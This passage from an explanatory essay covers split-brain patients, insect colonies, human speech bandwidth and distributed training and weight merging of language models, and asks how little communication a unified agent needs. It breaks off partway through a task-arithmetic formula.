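Researchers have long thought that different parts of the corpus callosum carry different kinds of information, so the problems caused by a partial cut should depend on which part is cut. *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* (Santander, Bekir and colleagues, 2025) reports results that do not fit this view. *A severed brain reveals an astonishing power to reroute communication* (Petrova, 2025) describes the study, which compared scans of six patients with those of 100 healthy adults. Four patients had complete cuts, one still had about 62% of the corpus callosum, and another, BT, had only about 10%. BT's surgeon had meant to cut all of it but stopped about a centimetre short because of a problem with an artery, according to *New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025).

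In the patients with complete cuts, activity in the two hemispheres was largely unsynchronized. The same team reported in a poster for the Cognitive Neuroscience Society that a few networks for sensing and movement still seemed coordinated. In BT and the other patient with a partial cut, coordination between the hemispheres looked almost normal.

Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, gave BT and three of the other patients simple tasks. In one, the researchers touched one of the patient's fingers while the patient could not see, and the patient had to indicate the same spot on that hand or the other. In another, the patient had to name an object by feeling it with the left hand.

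| Patient | Corpus callosum | Touch, same hand | Touch, opposite hand | Naming by left hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BT | About 1 cm left | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 4 of 5 |
| NR | Fully cut | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 3 of 5 |
| TJ | Fully cut | 26 of 26 | 4 of 30 | 0 of 1 |
| LJ | Fully cut | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 5 |

Guessing would give the right answer to the touch task 20–25% of the time. TJ insisted that she felt nothing when she held an object in her left hand, even though she could point to touches on that hand perfectly. BT passed every test, although Bekir and colleagues had expected him to share only visual information between his hemispheres, because researchers associate the remaining part of his corpus callosum with vision.

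BT is only one patient, and the tests were short and simple enough to miss subtler problems. Researchers also tested him about six years after his operation. Other patients with similar remnants had difficulties when tested within six months, so BT's brain may have gradually rerouted its signals. Bekir and colleagues also suggest there may be a threshold, since one patient who did less well may have had a smaller remnant. Tononi and Koch's theory predicts a threshold too, but theirs concerns the number of conscious minds, which these tasks do not measure.

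If there is a threshold, it cannot be a fixed number of fibres in the corpus callosum. People born without a corpus callosum often show none of the usual signs of disconnection, probably because their brains develop differently.

A tenth of the corpus callosum is also a large connection. Petrova estimates the total at about 200 million fibres, and Fernandez at about 250 million. If they are spread evenly, BT has at least 20 million left. Even at one bit per second each, those fibres could carry 20 million bits per second, or 200,000 of Hinton's 100-bit sentences. The useful amount may be much smaller, because many fibres probably carry similar information. But the result is not evidence that two hemispheres could work together this well by exchanging a few words.

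BT's hemispheres had also worked together for 22 years before the operation, so unlike the newcomers in Weber and Camerer's experiment, they already had a shared code. His case shows how little connection can keep a brain working as one, but two brains that had developed separately might need much more.

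## How little communication a unified insect colony needs

At least 20 million nerve fibres connect the hemispheres of BT's brain. Worker bees have no such connection and coordinate mostly by smell, touch and vibration. Yet a honeybee colony meets both conditions that West and colleagues set for a transition in individuality. Insect colonies can therefore show how little information a united group needs to exchange.

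### Building without a plan

Thousands or even millions of termites can build a mound together without any termite directing the work. One termite drops a pellet of soil, and the changed heap prompts the next termite to add another. In 1959 the French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé named this process stigmergy, meaning coordination through traces left in a shared environment instead of direct messages. AI agents can coordinate in a similar way through shared files.

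Bonabeau, Theraulaz and colleagues (1997) describe how *Macrotermes* termites build pillars. The workers mix their pellets with a pheromone, a chemical that affects other members of the species, and at first drop them at random. Once a heap reaches a critical size, its smell attracts workers who add more pellets, and it grows into a pillar. This works only with enough builders. Suppose the smell of a pellet lasts five minutes. If a termite passes every ten minutes, the smell fades before the next one arrives, and the pellets stay scattered. If one passes every minute, termites following the same rule build pillars.

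Building the queen's chamber doesn't require a critical number of workers. The queen gives off a pheromone that gets weaker with distance, and workers build where its concentration falls within a certain range. When researchers moved a living queen, workers built walls at a roughly constant distance from her body, following its outline. They didn't do this around a wax model of a queen.

Biologists are less sure about the pheromone in the pellets. *A growth model driven by curvature reproduces geometric features* (2020) notes that there is little evidence for the pheromone, and that termites might respond to the curve of a surface or to the moisture evaporating from it. *Substrate evaporation drives collective construction in termites* (2024) favours evaporation. If that is right, the builders rely on a cue, because evaporation does not occur for the purpose of influencing termites, and they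 can coordinate much of their work without signals.

### The ants' choice between two bridges

Argentine ants lay pheromone as they walk and tend to follow it. In experiments around 1990, Jean-Louis Deneubourg, Simon Goss and their colleagues connected a nest of these ants to food by a bridge with two branches. When the branches were equally long, the ants used both at first, but nearly all the traffic eventually settled on one.

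Deneubourg, Aron and Goss (1990), in *The self-organizing exploratory pattern of the argentine ant*, explained this with a rule for the chance that an ant takes branch A:

P(A) = (k + A)ⁿ / [(k + A)ⁿ + (k + B)ⁿ]

Here A and B are the amounts of pheromone on the two branches. A larger k means ants need more pheromone before they show a clear preference, and a larger n means they favour the stronger trail more heavily. An n of about 2 fitted the experiment.

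Suppose k is 20, n is 2, and each ant leaves one unit of pheromone. If 40 ants have taken A and 20 have taken B, the chance that the next one takes A is 60² / (60² + 40²), or 69%. This is higher than A's 67% share of the pheromone, so that share tends to grow. If n were 1, the chance would be only 60%, and A's share would tend to shrink. The table shows the average result, with the chance updated after every 100 ants.

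| Ants so far | Pheromone on A | Pheromone on B | Chance of taking A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 20 | 69% |
| 160 | 109 | 51 | 77% |
| 260 | 186 | 74 | 83% |
| 360 | 269 | 91 | 87% |

This feedback usually helps the colony when one branch is shorter, as Goss, Aron and Deneubourg (1989) showed in *Self-organized shortcuts in the Argentine ant*. Ants that happen to take the shorter branch get back sooner, so that branch accumulates more pheromone early on.

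The same feedback can also trap the colony. If researchers add the shorter branch only after the ants have marked the longer one, Argentine ants do not switch. With 400 units on the old branch and none on the new one, each ant has only about a 1 in 440 chance of trying the shortcut under the rule. Bonabeau and colleagues report that another species, *Lasius niger*, can escape this trap because an ant halfway along the longer branch often notices, using its own memory, that it is walking almost at right angles to its goal and turns back. Argentine ants can also abandon a bad trail. In the field experiments of *Ants evade harmful food by active abandonment* (2024), they abandoned an established trail to sugar water after researchers poisoned the water.

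Deneubourg's rule describes the traffic, and individual ants may follow a simpler rule. In *Individual rules for trail pattern formation in Argentine ants (Linepithema humile)*, Perna, Granovskiy and colleagues (2012) analysed about 600,000 short stretches of movement by ants in an open arena. An ant's average turn was proportional to (L − R)/(L + R), where L and R are the estimated amounts of pheromone on its left and right. The average turn reached about 35 degrees when all the pheromone was on one side, and turns varied randomly by about as much.

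Perna and colleagues show that this randomness can turn a proportional response into a disproportionate choice. Suppose 60% of the pheromone is on the left. An ant's average turn to the left is then a fifth of its typical random error, and after one step the ant has a 58% chance of being left of where it would otherwise be. Over nine steps the bias grows ninefold, but the random errors partly cancel and grow only threefold, so the chance rises to 73%. In simulations with such ants, about 70% of the traffic settled on one branch. The colony can make a fairly clear choice even though each ant only compares the smell on its two sides.

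### A few bits in a dance

Honeybees have a more elaborate signal, the waggle dance. A forager that has found food runs across the comb while waggling her body, circles back and repeats the run. The run's angle from vertical gives the food's direction relative to the sun, and a longer run means the food is further away.

The biologists J. B. S. Haldane and Helen Spurway estimated in 1954 that the direction carries about 2 bits. E. O. Wilson put the odour trail of a fire ant at a similar few bits in 1962. Schürch and Ratnieks (2015), in *The spatial information content of the honey bee waggle dance*, used newer measurements and included distance as well. They assumed that, before the dance, the food could be at any distance up to 14 kilometres. The dance narrows this to an estimate with a typical error of 147 metres, which leaves as much uncertainty as an evenly spread range of about 608 metres.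 The information about distance is therefore

log₂(14,000 / 608) = 4.5 bits.

Direction adds 2.9 bits, enough to pick out one of seven or eight equal slices of a circle. A separate calculation for distance and direction together gave 7.3 bits, enough to pick out one of about 160 equally likely places. The amount of information depends on what the receiver already knows. If she can rule out everything beyond 7 kilometres, the distance gives her about one bit less.

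Bees that follow a dance may get slightly more information from it than this. Wang et al. (2025) filmed dances and used radar to track the bees that had followed them. These bees searched more precisely than single waggle runs would allow, as if they had averaged about eight runs, though their memory of the landscape may also have helped. Averaging eight independent runs would reduce the error to about a third, which adds at most 1.5 bits each for distance and direction. Even with these extra bits, a dance would carry about a tenth as much information as one of Hinton's 100-bit sentences.

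Colonies often manage without much of this information. *Network-based diffusion analysis reveals context-specific dominance of dance communication in foraging honeybees* (2020) cites experiments in which researchers made the direction in the dance meaningless. This rarely made the colony worse at collecting food, perhaps because the dance also reminds bees of places they know and lets them smell what the dancer has found. A few bits can also be enough because bees largely inherit the ability to respond to them, whereas Weber and Camerer's newcomers had to learn their partners' shorthand.

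### How a swarm settles on a home

The dance matters more when bees move to a new nest. In spring, the old queen and roughly half of the workers leave the hive and cluster on a branch. Several hundred scouts search for a tree hollow or similar cavity, and those that find one dance to advertise it. Other scouts follow the dances, inspect the sites themselves and may then dance too.

Seeley and Visscher (2003), in *Choosing a home*, tested whether a swarm leaves once all its dancers agree, as biologists used to think. On a nearly treeless island off Maine, they gave swarms of about 7,500 bees a choice of two nest boxes. They recorded the dances, counted the scouts at each box, and listened for piping, the sound scouts make to tell the other bees to warm up their flight muscles.

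Piping consistently began when 10–15 or more scouts were at one box at the same time. Agreement among the dancers was neither necessary nor sufficient. On one day, a swarm twice began piping while its dancers were almost evenly divided between the boxes. Another swarm took off without unanimous dancing. The scouts respond to a quorum, as bacteria do, but they detect it at the nest site and carry the news back to the swarm. Seeley and Visscher suggest that a quorum balances speed and accuracy better than waiting for everyone to agree.

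Two equally good sites could still leave the scouts split. Seeley et al. (2011) found that scouts help prevent this with a stop signal, in which a scout butts a dancer with her head and makes a short vibrating sound. One signal has little immediate effect, but a dancer who receives several becomes more likely to stop dancing.

The researchers marked scouts from one of two identical boxes with pink paint and scouts from the other with yellow. While the swarms were deciding, dancers received 213 stop signals from scouts of the rival box and only 24 from scouts of their own. When there were two boxes, 66% of dancers received stop signals, but only 26% did when there was one. Once piping began, scouts gave stop signals to dancers for both boxes indiscriminately, which probably helps to gather all the scouts for the flight.

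Stopping rivals breaks a tie because it removes a larger share of the smaller camp's dancers. Suppose that 60 scouts dance for site A and 40 for an equally good site B. Stop signals pass when members of the two camps meet, so both camps lose the same number of dancers, say 12. That is 20% of the larger camp but 30% of the smaller one. The 24 stopped scouts then follow the remaining dances, 48 for A and 28 for B, so about 15 join A and 9 join B. The split is now 63 to 37. If scouts instead stopped every dancer they met, both camps would lose the same percentage and the split would stay at 60 to 40.

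Scouts also find sites on their own, and equally good sites attract equal numbers this way, which pulls the camps back towards a tie. Stop signals therefore have to be frequent enough to overcome that pull. Pais, Hogan and colleagues (2013), in *A Mechanism for Value-Sensitive Decision-Making*, worked out how frequent. If both sites have value v, in the model's units, the stop signals must be stronger than

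4v³ / (v² − 1)².

This threshold is about 3.6 when v is 2 but 0.9 when v is 5. A swarm with a stop-signal strength of 2 would therefore choose at random between two good sites but remain undecided between two poor ones. Indecision between poor sites is useful because some scouts remain uncommitted and may find a better one. In the model, if no better site turned up, the swarm could break the tie by strengthening its signals before its food ran out, but researchers have not observed this.

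Seeley et al. compare the swarm to a model of decisions in primate brains. In that model, each group of neurons gathers noisy evidence for one option, gradually loses it, and inhibits the other groups. The first group to reach a threshold determines the choice. Scouts likewise recruit others to a site, gradually give up dancing for it, and stop scouts that dance for rival sites, until one site reaches a quorum. Pais et al. found that the bee model also resembles the statistically best way of trading speed against accuracy, but that the model did not achieve this with the settings they studied.

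The parallel is good evidence that a swarm can be a higher-level agent, at least for this decision. Its choice depends on information that no single bee has, and it can pick the better of two sites without any bee comparing them. The bees do this with a dance that conveys a few bits of information and a stop signal that means roughly "not there". But the scouts have no reason to deceive one another, because they will all live in the nest they choose.

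### Queen pheromones

The interests of bees in a colony differ most over reproduction. Worker ants, bees and wasps can usually produce sons without mating. *Queen pheromones in Temnothorax ants* (2011) points out that a worker is related by 1/2 to her own sons but only by 1/4 to the queen's. Yet workers rarely lay eggs while a fertile queen is present, in large part because of chemicals from the queen.

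Laurent Keller and Peter Nonacs argued in 1993 that the queen's pheromone is more likely to be an honest signal of her fertility than a means of suppressing workers against their own interests. They thought suppression was unlikely to last, because natural selection would favour workers that resisted it. A worker who detects the signal may leave more copies of her genes by helping to raise the queen's offspring than by laying eggs that other workers might destroy.

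Evidence from several species supports the second explanation. In social wasps, the waxy hydrocarbons on a female's body vary with her fertility, so workers that lay eggs smell more like queens. According to *Effects of juvenile hormone in fertility and fertility-signaling in workers* (2021), other workers can therefore find and attack them. *Hormonal pleiotropy helps maintain queen signal honesty in a highly eusocial wasp* (2017) suggests that the signal is hard to fake because the same hormone affects both fertility and smell. Queens of the common wasp also mark their eggs with one of these chemicals, which helps workers recognise eggs laid by other workers.

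Workers of the Cape honeybee sometimes invade colonies of another subspecies and lay eggs there. *Reproductive parasitism by worker honey bees suppressed by queens* (Mumoki, Pirk and colleagues, 2018) reports that the host queen's pheromone suppressed the invaders' ovaries too. The honest-signal theory doesn't easily explain this, because the invaders gain little by helping an unrelated queen and so would be expected to ignore her. The suppression looks like control, but it could also be a response that evolved in the parasites' own colonies, where it benefited them, and that host queens can now exploit.

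In 2014, Annette Van Oystaeyen and colleagues reported that similar hydrocarbons stop workers from reproducing in an ant, a wasp and a bumblebee, whose ancestors became social independently. Holman (2014), in *Bumblebee size polymorphism and worker response to queen pheromone*, confirmed the bumblebee result in a blind experiment. Van Oystaeyen's team inferred that queen pheromones evolved from fertility signals that solitary ancestors used. If so, the chemicals probably appeared before the groups they now help to organise, as cell memory did, and did not create those groups by themselves.

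A worker mainly needs to know whether a fertile queen is present, which takes at most one bit. That can be enough to determine who reproduces because colony members are related, probably closely when workers first evolved, and because workers police one another.

### Sensors in social and solitary bees

Communication takes resources even when each message conveys little. Ants and honeybees have some of the largest families of smell-receptor genes of any insects, and large brain regions for processing smells. They have to recognise nestmates and tell many odours apart.

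Sweat bees have gained and lost social life several times, so they help show whether living in groups causes this investment. Bernadette Wittwer and colleagues compared 36 species in 2017. According to *Evolution of olfactory circuits in insects* (2020), social species had more densely packed sensors on their antennae than solitary species with social ancestors. The same difference appeared between social and solitary populations of a single species.

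This suggests that bees lose some of their sensors when they no longer need them for social life. It does not show that the sensors evolved after bees became social, because the comparison covers only the loss of social life. The pattern may not extend to other groups or to genes. *Evolution of odorant receptor repertoires across Hymenoptera* (2024) found no link between the evolution of smell-receptor genes and that of worker castes across ants, bees, wasps and their relatives. Social life may affect how many sensors an insect grows without requiring new kinds of receptor.

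### What a colony cannot do with so few bits

Ants, bees and termites show that a group can be strongly united even if its members exchange very little information. This is possible partly because evolution has already given each member a good rule, as it did for the cells of *Volvox*. Signals only have to trigger the right part of a worker's repertoire.

A colony has much more trouble with problems that its rules do not cover. A dance can direct scouts to a hollow tree, but it cannot indicate that the entrance faces the wrong way or that the floor is damp, so every scout has to fly there and judge the site herself. A honeybee also has no known signal for passing on the map of the landscape that she builds up over weeks of foraging, so most of that knowledge is lost when she dies.

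Swarms also avoid List and Pettit's discursive dilemma only because they choose between sites without voting on the reasons. A colony could not draw up a budget in which January's decision limits September's, or agree on a new division of labour to deal with a danger its ancestors never met. People can do these things by talking, although human societies are much less united than a beehive.

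## Why language has not made human societies into single agents

People can talk about far more than the location of food or a nest site, and they can pass on what they know to children who will improve on it. If one villager takes 100 days to work out how to build a good boat and 2 days to teach someone else, a village of 50 can learn in a total of 198 days of work, or about 4 days per person. If all 50 worked it out separately, they would need 5,000 days. The advantage seems to grow with the size of the group. *Long-term gene–culture coevolution and the human evolutionary transition* (Waring and Wood, 2021) cites evidence from Oceania that larger populations had more complex technology.

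Yet the villagers still have their own children and boats, and they quarrel over the catch. Humans communicate better than bees, but human societies are less united than beehives, so better communication is not enough to turn a group into a single agent.

### How fast people exchange information

Language may be too slow to unite people. In *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019) measured its speed by recording 170 people reading versions of the same 15 short texts in 17 languages. They counted the syllables each person read per second, leaving out long pauses. They used separate collections of written text to work out how hard each syllable is to predict from the one before it in the same word. A syllable carries 5 bits if it is as hard to predict as one of 32 equally likely syllables. They multiplied the bits per syllable by the syllables per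 second to get the information rate.

The average information rate was 39 bits per second. Basque has 4.8 bits per syllable and Vietnamese has 8.0, but people tend to speak faster in languages that carry less information per syllable. At the average rate, a person would say about eight syllables of Basque per second, or five of Vietnamese. Information rate still varied between languages, but less than speaking speed did.

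A listener learns less than this, because they can use the whole conversation to predict what comes next, not just the previous syllable. English text carries only about 1 bit per letter for a reader who uses all the context. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) uses this to calculate that a narrator speaking at a comfortable 160 words per minute conveys 13 bits per second. *What Needs to be Known* (2025) cites a similar estimate for speech at the level of words. Hinton's 100-bit sentence, spoken every five seconds, would be 20 bits per second, between the two figures.

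Zheng and Meister argue that people do almost everything at roughly 10 bits per second. They count how many different outcomes a person could have produced in a given time, and ignore differences that don't affect the task, such as how hard a typist hits each key. A Rubik's cube, for example, has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so someone who memorises one before solving it blindfolded has taken in 65 bits. Every row below except the first comes from a record-breaking performance.

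| Activity | Information | Time | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing English at 120 words per minute | 10 bits | 1 second | 10 |
| Memorising a Rubik's cube | 65 bits | 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Memorising the order of a pack of cards | 226 bits | 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
| Memorising random 0s and 1s | 1,467 bits | 5 minutes | 4.9 |

Their full list also includes reading, at 28–45 bits per second, and recognising objects, at 30–50, so 10 is a rough figure rather than a strict limit. It is still tiny compared with the 1.6 billion bits per second that they estimate the colour-sensitive cells of one eye can transmit.

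The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that the rate would be vastly higher with them included. Sauerbrei and a colleague, Pruszynski, later replied in *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (2025). But Sauerbrei found the argument for the estimate convincing for conscious tasks, which matter most when people exchange ideas.

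*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) adds that all of these measurements come from people using their bodies, so they cannot rule out a faster stream of plans inside the brain. It also points out that a few words can convey a lot when the speaker and listener share a language, a history and a situation. If two climbers have agreed on four escape routes, a 2-bit shout is enough to choose one, even if describing the route would take 1,000 bits.

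A faster connection might not help much. Zheng and Meister predict that a person with a brain implant would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, no faster than by telephone. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that perhaps no amount of neural engineering could get around this limit. Jiang expects implants to bring real gains at first, but thinks further gains will depend on how quickly people can form intentions and confirm that they want to express them.

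The limit matters more in large groups because people can follow only one conversation at a time. If each of 1,000 employees learns something every day that takes a minute to explain, hearing all of it would take each employee more than 16 hours a day. Broadcasting lets one person reach millions of listeners, but each listener can still follow only one person at a time.

### Stalled, under way or not a transition at all

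Biologists disagree about whether human societies are becoming individuals in the evolutionary sense. In 2007 Stephen Stearns suggested that humans have stalled partway through this transition. As Waring and Wood explain, Stearns reasoned that migration makes groups more alike genetically and trade makes them depend on one another, and that both weaken natural selection between groups.

A standard model from population genetics shows how little migration this takes. If each group receives M migrants per generation, the share of genetic variation that lies between groups is about

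1 / (1 + 4M).

When each group receives one migrant per generation, 20% of genetic variation is between groups, and with ten migrants only about 2% is. With so little variation between groups, competition between them is unlikely to spread a gene that helps the group but harms its carrier.

Waring and Wood think that a transition is still under way, but that culture is driving it. People who join a new group often adopt its customs, so groups can stay culturally distinct while their genes mix. Culture can also change much faster than genes. In *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution*, Waring and Wood compare the two using an equation from animal breeding:

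change per year = h²S / G

Here h² is the share of the variation in a trait that is due to inheritance, S is how far those who pass the trait on differ from the average, and G is the number of years between generations. For culture, G is the time between learning something and passing it on. If people teach a technique a year after learning it but have children at 25, culture changes 25 times as fast as genes, provided h² and S are the same for both.

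Waring and Wood also cite evidence that a group can succeed in ways that harm its members. Early farmers had worse health and nutrition than their ancestors, yet organised and well-armed farming states spread across most of the world. But culture has not always changed quickly. Stone tools stayed much the same for nearly 2 million years, which they accept as strong evidence that genes once limited what people could learn from each other.

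To track the transition, they propose measuring how much culture, compared with genes, explains people's behaviour and other traits, and how much of the variation in reproductive success lies between groups. To illustrate the second measure, suppose two couples in one village have 1 and 3 children, and two in another have 3 and 5. The variance between the villages is 1 and the total variance is 2, so half of the variation lies between groups. If each couple had 2 children in the first village and 4 in the second, the share would be 100%.

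This measures how far people share a fate, which is not quite the same as how united they are. A drought that halved the number of births in one village could raise the share without changing how the villagers treat each other. Nautilus describes a similar argument from Waring and Wood, that survival now depends more on hospitals, schools and other shared systems than on an individual's genes or intelligence. That is good evidence that people depend on these systems, but they can still come into conflict with them, as when a patient disputes a hospital bill. Waring and Wood's claim that societies will become "superorganisms" is still a prediction.

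Dinah Davison and colleagues argued in 2021 that a cultural transition in individuality has already happened, but the new individual they describe consists of skills and customs, not people. A community holds this body of culture and passes it on when the community grows and divides. In his slides, Szathmáry calls such an entity a "sociont" and compares the linking of its parts to the joining of genes into chromosomes. This account of how culture evolves could be correct even if the people who carry the culture remain separate individuals.

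Other researchers doubt that human groups qualify as single agents. Szathmáry writes that units show very limited conflict after a transition, and he considers human groups too short-lived for a transition in the purely biological sense. The psychologist Selin Kesebir accepts that societies have some features of a superorganism, such as ways of resolving conflict, but notes that their membership is fluid and that people belong to several groups at once. Unlike a liver cell, which cannot move to another body, an employee can join a rival company.

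The doubters have the better case about today's societies, since people can still reproduce outside any particular group and often put their own families first. But Waring and Wood may be right about the direction of change, because their argument does not require the transition to be complete.

### Faster media and larger groups

People might remain separate because they exchange too little information or because they want different things. If too little information is the cause, faster media should have produced larger or more closely united groups, whereas if conflicting interests are the cause, faster media should mostly have connected people without uniting them.

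Writing is the form of language most likely to have made groups larger. Robin and colleagues describe it as the point at which people could store unlimited information outside their heads. Officials could keep laws and tax records for longer than anyone could remember them, which gave governments the kind of record that the groups List and Pettit describe need to stay consistent. But the Inca Empire governed millions of people without writing as we know it, keeping its accounts on knotted cords. And a shared alphabet and language did not unite the ancient Greek cities, which spent centuries fighting one another.

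Later media had mixed effects too. Printing helped people who would never meet think of themselves as members of one nation, but it also spread the ideas of the Reformation, which split western Christianity. Newspapers and telegraph lines connected the northern and southern United States before they went to war in 1861. Billions of people began using the internet between 2000 and 2020, but no two members of the United Nations merged in those years, and East Timor, Montenegro and South Sudan became independent.

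These cases suggest that a new medium can strengthen whatever groups people already want to form, including ones that want to break away. Much else changed at the same time, though, so the medium's effect is hard to isolate. A country is also only one kind of group. The internet, for example, has made it far easier for volunteers with a common aim to find each other and write an encyclopaedia together.

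Supporters of the bandwidth explanation could also reply that none of these media greatly increased how much one person can absorb. Zheng and Meister calculate that someone who took in 10 bits per second, day and night, for 100 years would acquire less than 4 gigabytes. A library or the internet gives people more to choose from but doesn't make them read faster.

### Armies, companies and twins

An army can act as one on very little information, since an order to advance or retreat takes only one bit. Getting soldiers to obey is harder, because each is safer staying back while the others fight, and a clearer order does not change that. Armies give them reasons to fight by paying them, punishing deserters and building loyalty within small units.

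Companies use incentives too. Suppose extra effort costs an employee the equivalent of $20 and earns the company $100. If ten employees share the profits equally, that employee gets only $10 back, so the effort isn't worthwhile. A 30% commission would pay the employee $30, which makes the effort worthwhile even though the employee has learned nothing new about the work. Waring and Wood cite an argument by Powers and colleagues that institutions made large, complex societies possible by making cooperation benefit the individual.

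But the commission works only because the employee still wants the money for themselves, and they may leave if a competitor offers 40%. An institution can therefore get separate people to act together, sometimes for centuries, without making them parts of one individual. A worker bee needs no commission because she already leaves more copies of her genes by helping the colony.

These examples suggest that conflicting interests are the main explanation, but they don't fully separate the effect of interests from that of communication, because a group that could not communicate would have trouble setting up a commission. The cheap-talk model also leaves out the fact that language can change what people want, through teaching and persuasion.

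Identical twins show that differing genetic interests are not the whole explanation either. They are as closely related as the cells of one body and can talk freely, but they live as two people. Either twin can survive and have children without the other. Identical twins are also rare, so natural selection has had little opportunity to adapt people to having one. Close relatedness and a flexible language are evidently not enough to unite two agents that don't depend on each other and haven't evolved to work as a unit.

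### Bandwidth beyond human limits

Human history is good evidence that agents can share a language of unlimited scope for many thousands of years and remain separate. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen if they could exchange information as fast as Hinton's copies can.

A channel that fast might remove the need for some human institutions. Large companies have managers partly because no employee can listen to everyone else, and a system in which every member could do this might need far fewer managers. But a group whose members wanted different things would probably still need commissions or punishments.

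## What can be combined by sharing weights

A language model's weights contain far more information than people can say to one another. A trillion weights at 16 bits each are 16 trillion bits. A 400-gigabit-per-second link between computers can send them in 40 seconds. Reading them aloud would take about 13,000 years at the 39 bits per second of ordinary speech.

An AI system that receives another model's weights can run that model alongside its own or switch to it, but neither merges the two. Merging them requires a single set of weights that keeps what each had learned. Whether the system can get one depends largely on how much training history the two models share.

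### Copies that learn in step

Training relies on gradients. A gradient has one number for each weight, showing how the model's error would change if that weight rose slightly. The identical copies that Hinton describes share what they learn by averaging their gradients after every step, which is called data-parallel training.

If the batches of text are the same size, the average is exactly the gradient that a single copy would have computed from all the text. If one copy reads 100 documents and computes a gradient of 0.04 for a weight, and another reads a different 100 and computes 0.02, the average is 0.03. A single copy would have computed the same gradient from all 200 documents. Hinton's thousand students are therefore mathematically equivalent to one student who reads a thousand times as fast.

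The drawback is that every copy has to exchange a full gradient at every step and wait for the slowest copy. This is practical inside a data centre but very slow between distant ones.

### Synchronising every few dozen steps

In DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, each copy trains alone on its own text for a fixed number of steps, so their weights diverge. Each copy then sends the total change in its weights since the last exchange. The system averages these changes, uses the average to update the shared model, and starts every copy again from the result. With 30 steps between exchanges, the copies communicate a thirtieth as often as they would if they exchanged changes after every step.

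Newer versions save much more bandwidth. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes a system in which groups of chips no longer wait for one another. In simulations of training across eight data centres, it needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for data-parallel training. Models trained this way averaged 64.1% on benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for data-parallel training. The team also trained a 12-billion-weight model across four US regions, over links of 2–5 gigabits per second.

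Volunteers have done something similar over ordinary internet connections. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 72 billion weights, trained on up to 20 groups of chips at a time. The groups synchronised every 30 steps. From each block of 4,096 weights, a group sent only the 64 largest changes, rounded to 2 bits each, and carried the rest over to later rounds. Each message came to about a fifth of a bit per weight, and each exchange took 70 seconds after 20 minutes of computing. The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 80.6% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model trained in the usual way on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6% and 84.3%.

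*DiLoCoX* (2025) reports training a model with 107 billion weights over a 1-gigabit network. *AutoLoCo* (2026) adjusts the interval between exchanges during training and needed 27% fewer exchanges than DiLoCo without losing performance. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) lets the copies differ slightly after each exchange. Copies that start out identical can evidently remain one model while exchanging a tiny fraction of the bits that Hinton counts.

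The Covenant project could easily combine its participants' copies of the model, but the participants were strangers who received rewards for contributing. This gave them a reason to cheat, for example by copying someone else's update. Lidin and colleagues therefore tested samples of the updates to see whether they reduced the model's error. Each participant had been assigned particular text, and an update got a negative score if it helped more on other text than on the assigned text. They also scaled down unusually large updates so that nobody could dominate the combined result. An average of about 24 participants submitted updates in each round, and the system used about 17 of the updates.

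Averaging also shrinks changes that point in different directions. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) found that the changes computed by different copies have very little in common. They are almost at right angles to each other, so the average of 16 is only a quarter as long as each one. With 16 copies, averaging the lengths and directions of the changes separately for most of the model raised its average score on text benchmarks from 52.7% to 54.5%.

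Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026) report in *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* that quality falls with more copies or more steps between exchanges, because the copies drift further apart. In tests with up to 128 copies, a better way of combining the changes narrowed the gap with data-parallel training but did not close it.

### Two networks that average to nothing

In the extreme case, where two networks have never synchronised, averaging their weights can destroy what they have learned, even if both have learned exactly the same thing.

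A small example shows why. Inside a network, hidden units each take in numbers, combine them and pass on a result. Many use a rule called relu, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose two networks, each with two hidden units, both compute

2·relu(x) − relu(−x).

Each unit multiplies x by its input weight, applies relu, and multiplies the result by its output weight. The network adds the two results. The networks differ only in the order of their two units.

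| | Unit 1: input, output weight | Unit 2: input, output weight | Result for x = 3 | Result for x = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 1, 2 | −1, −1 | 6 | −3 |
| Network B | −1, −1 | 1, 2 | 6 | −3 |
| Average of A and B | 0, 0.5 | 0, 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The input weights cancel, so the averaged network outputs zero for every x. The order of the hidden units doesn't affect what a network does, and chance determines that order during training. Ten hidden units can be arranged in 3.6 million different orders, and real layers have thousands of units.

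We can fix this by putting the units in matching order before averaging. Swapping the units of network B makes it identical to A, so averaging does no harm. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, developed three ways of finding a good match in larger networks. They aligned two independently trained image-recognition networks so well that every mixture of the two sets of weights worked about as well as the originals.

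Researchers picture a network's possible weights as a landscape in which each location is one set of weights and height is the network's error. Two good networks usually lie in different basins with high ground between them, but reordering the units of one can move it into the other's basin. Ainsworth and colleagues argued that after reordering there is often nearly a single basin, though they also found a counterexample. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) notes that the average of several unaligned networks may not lie in any basin, and so merges networks in pairs.

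Reordering also assumes that each unit in one network has a rough counterpart in the other. This is plausible for two networks of the same design that learned the same task, but much less so for a law model and a chip-design model from rival companies, which may differ in size and in how computation is divided among their units.

### Adding changes to a common ancestor

Developers usually avoid the problem by merging versions of one trained model that have each been fine-tuned, or trained further on a narrower subject. These versions, often called experts, inherit the order of the original's units and tend to stay in the same basin.

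The standard method is task arithmetic. For each expert, developers subtract the original weights from the expert's weights to find what fine-tuning changed. They then add the experts' changes to the original:

merged weights = original weights + λ × (sum of the changes),

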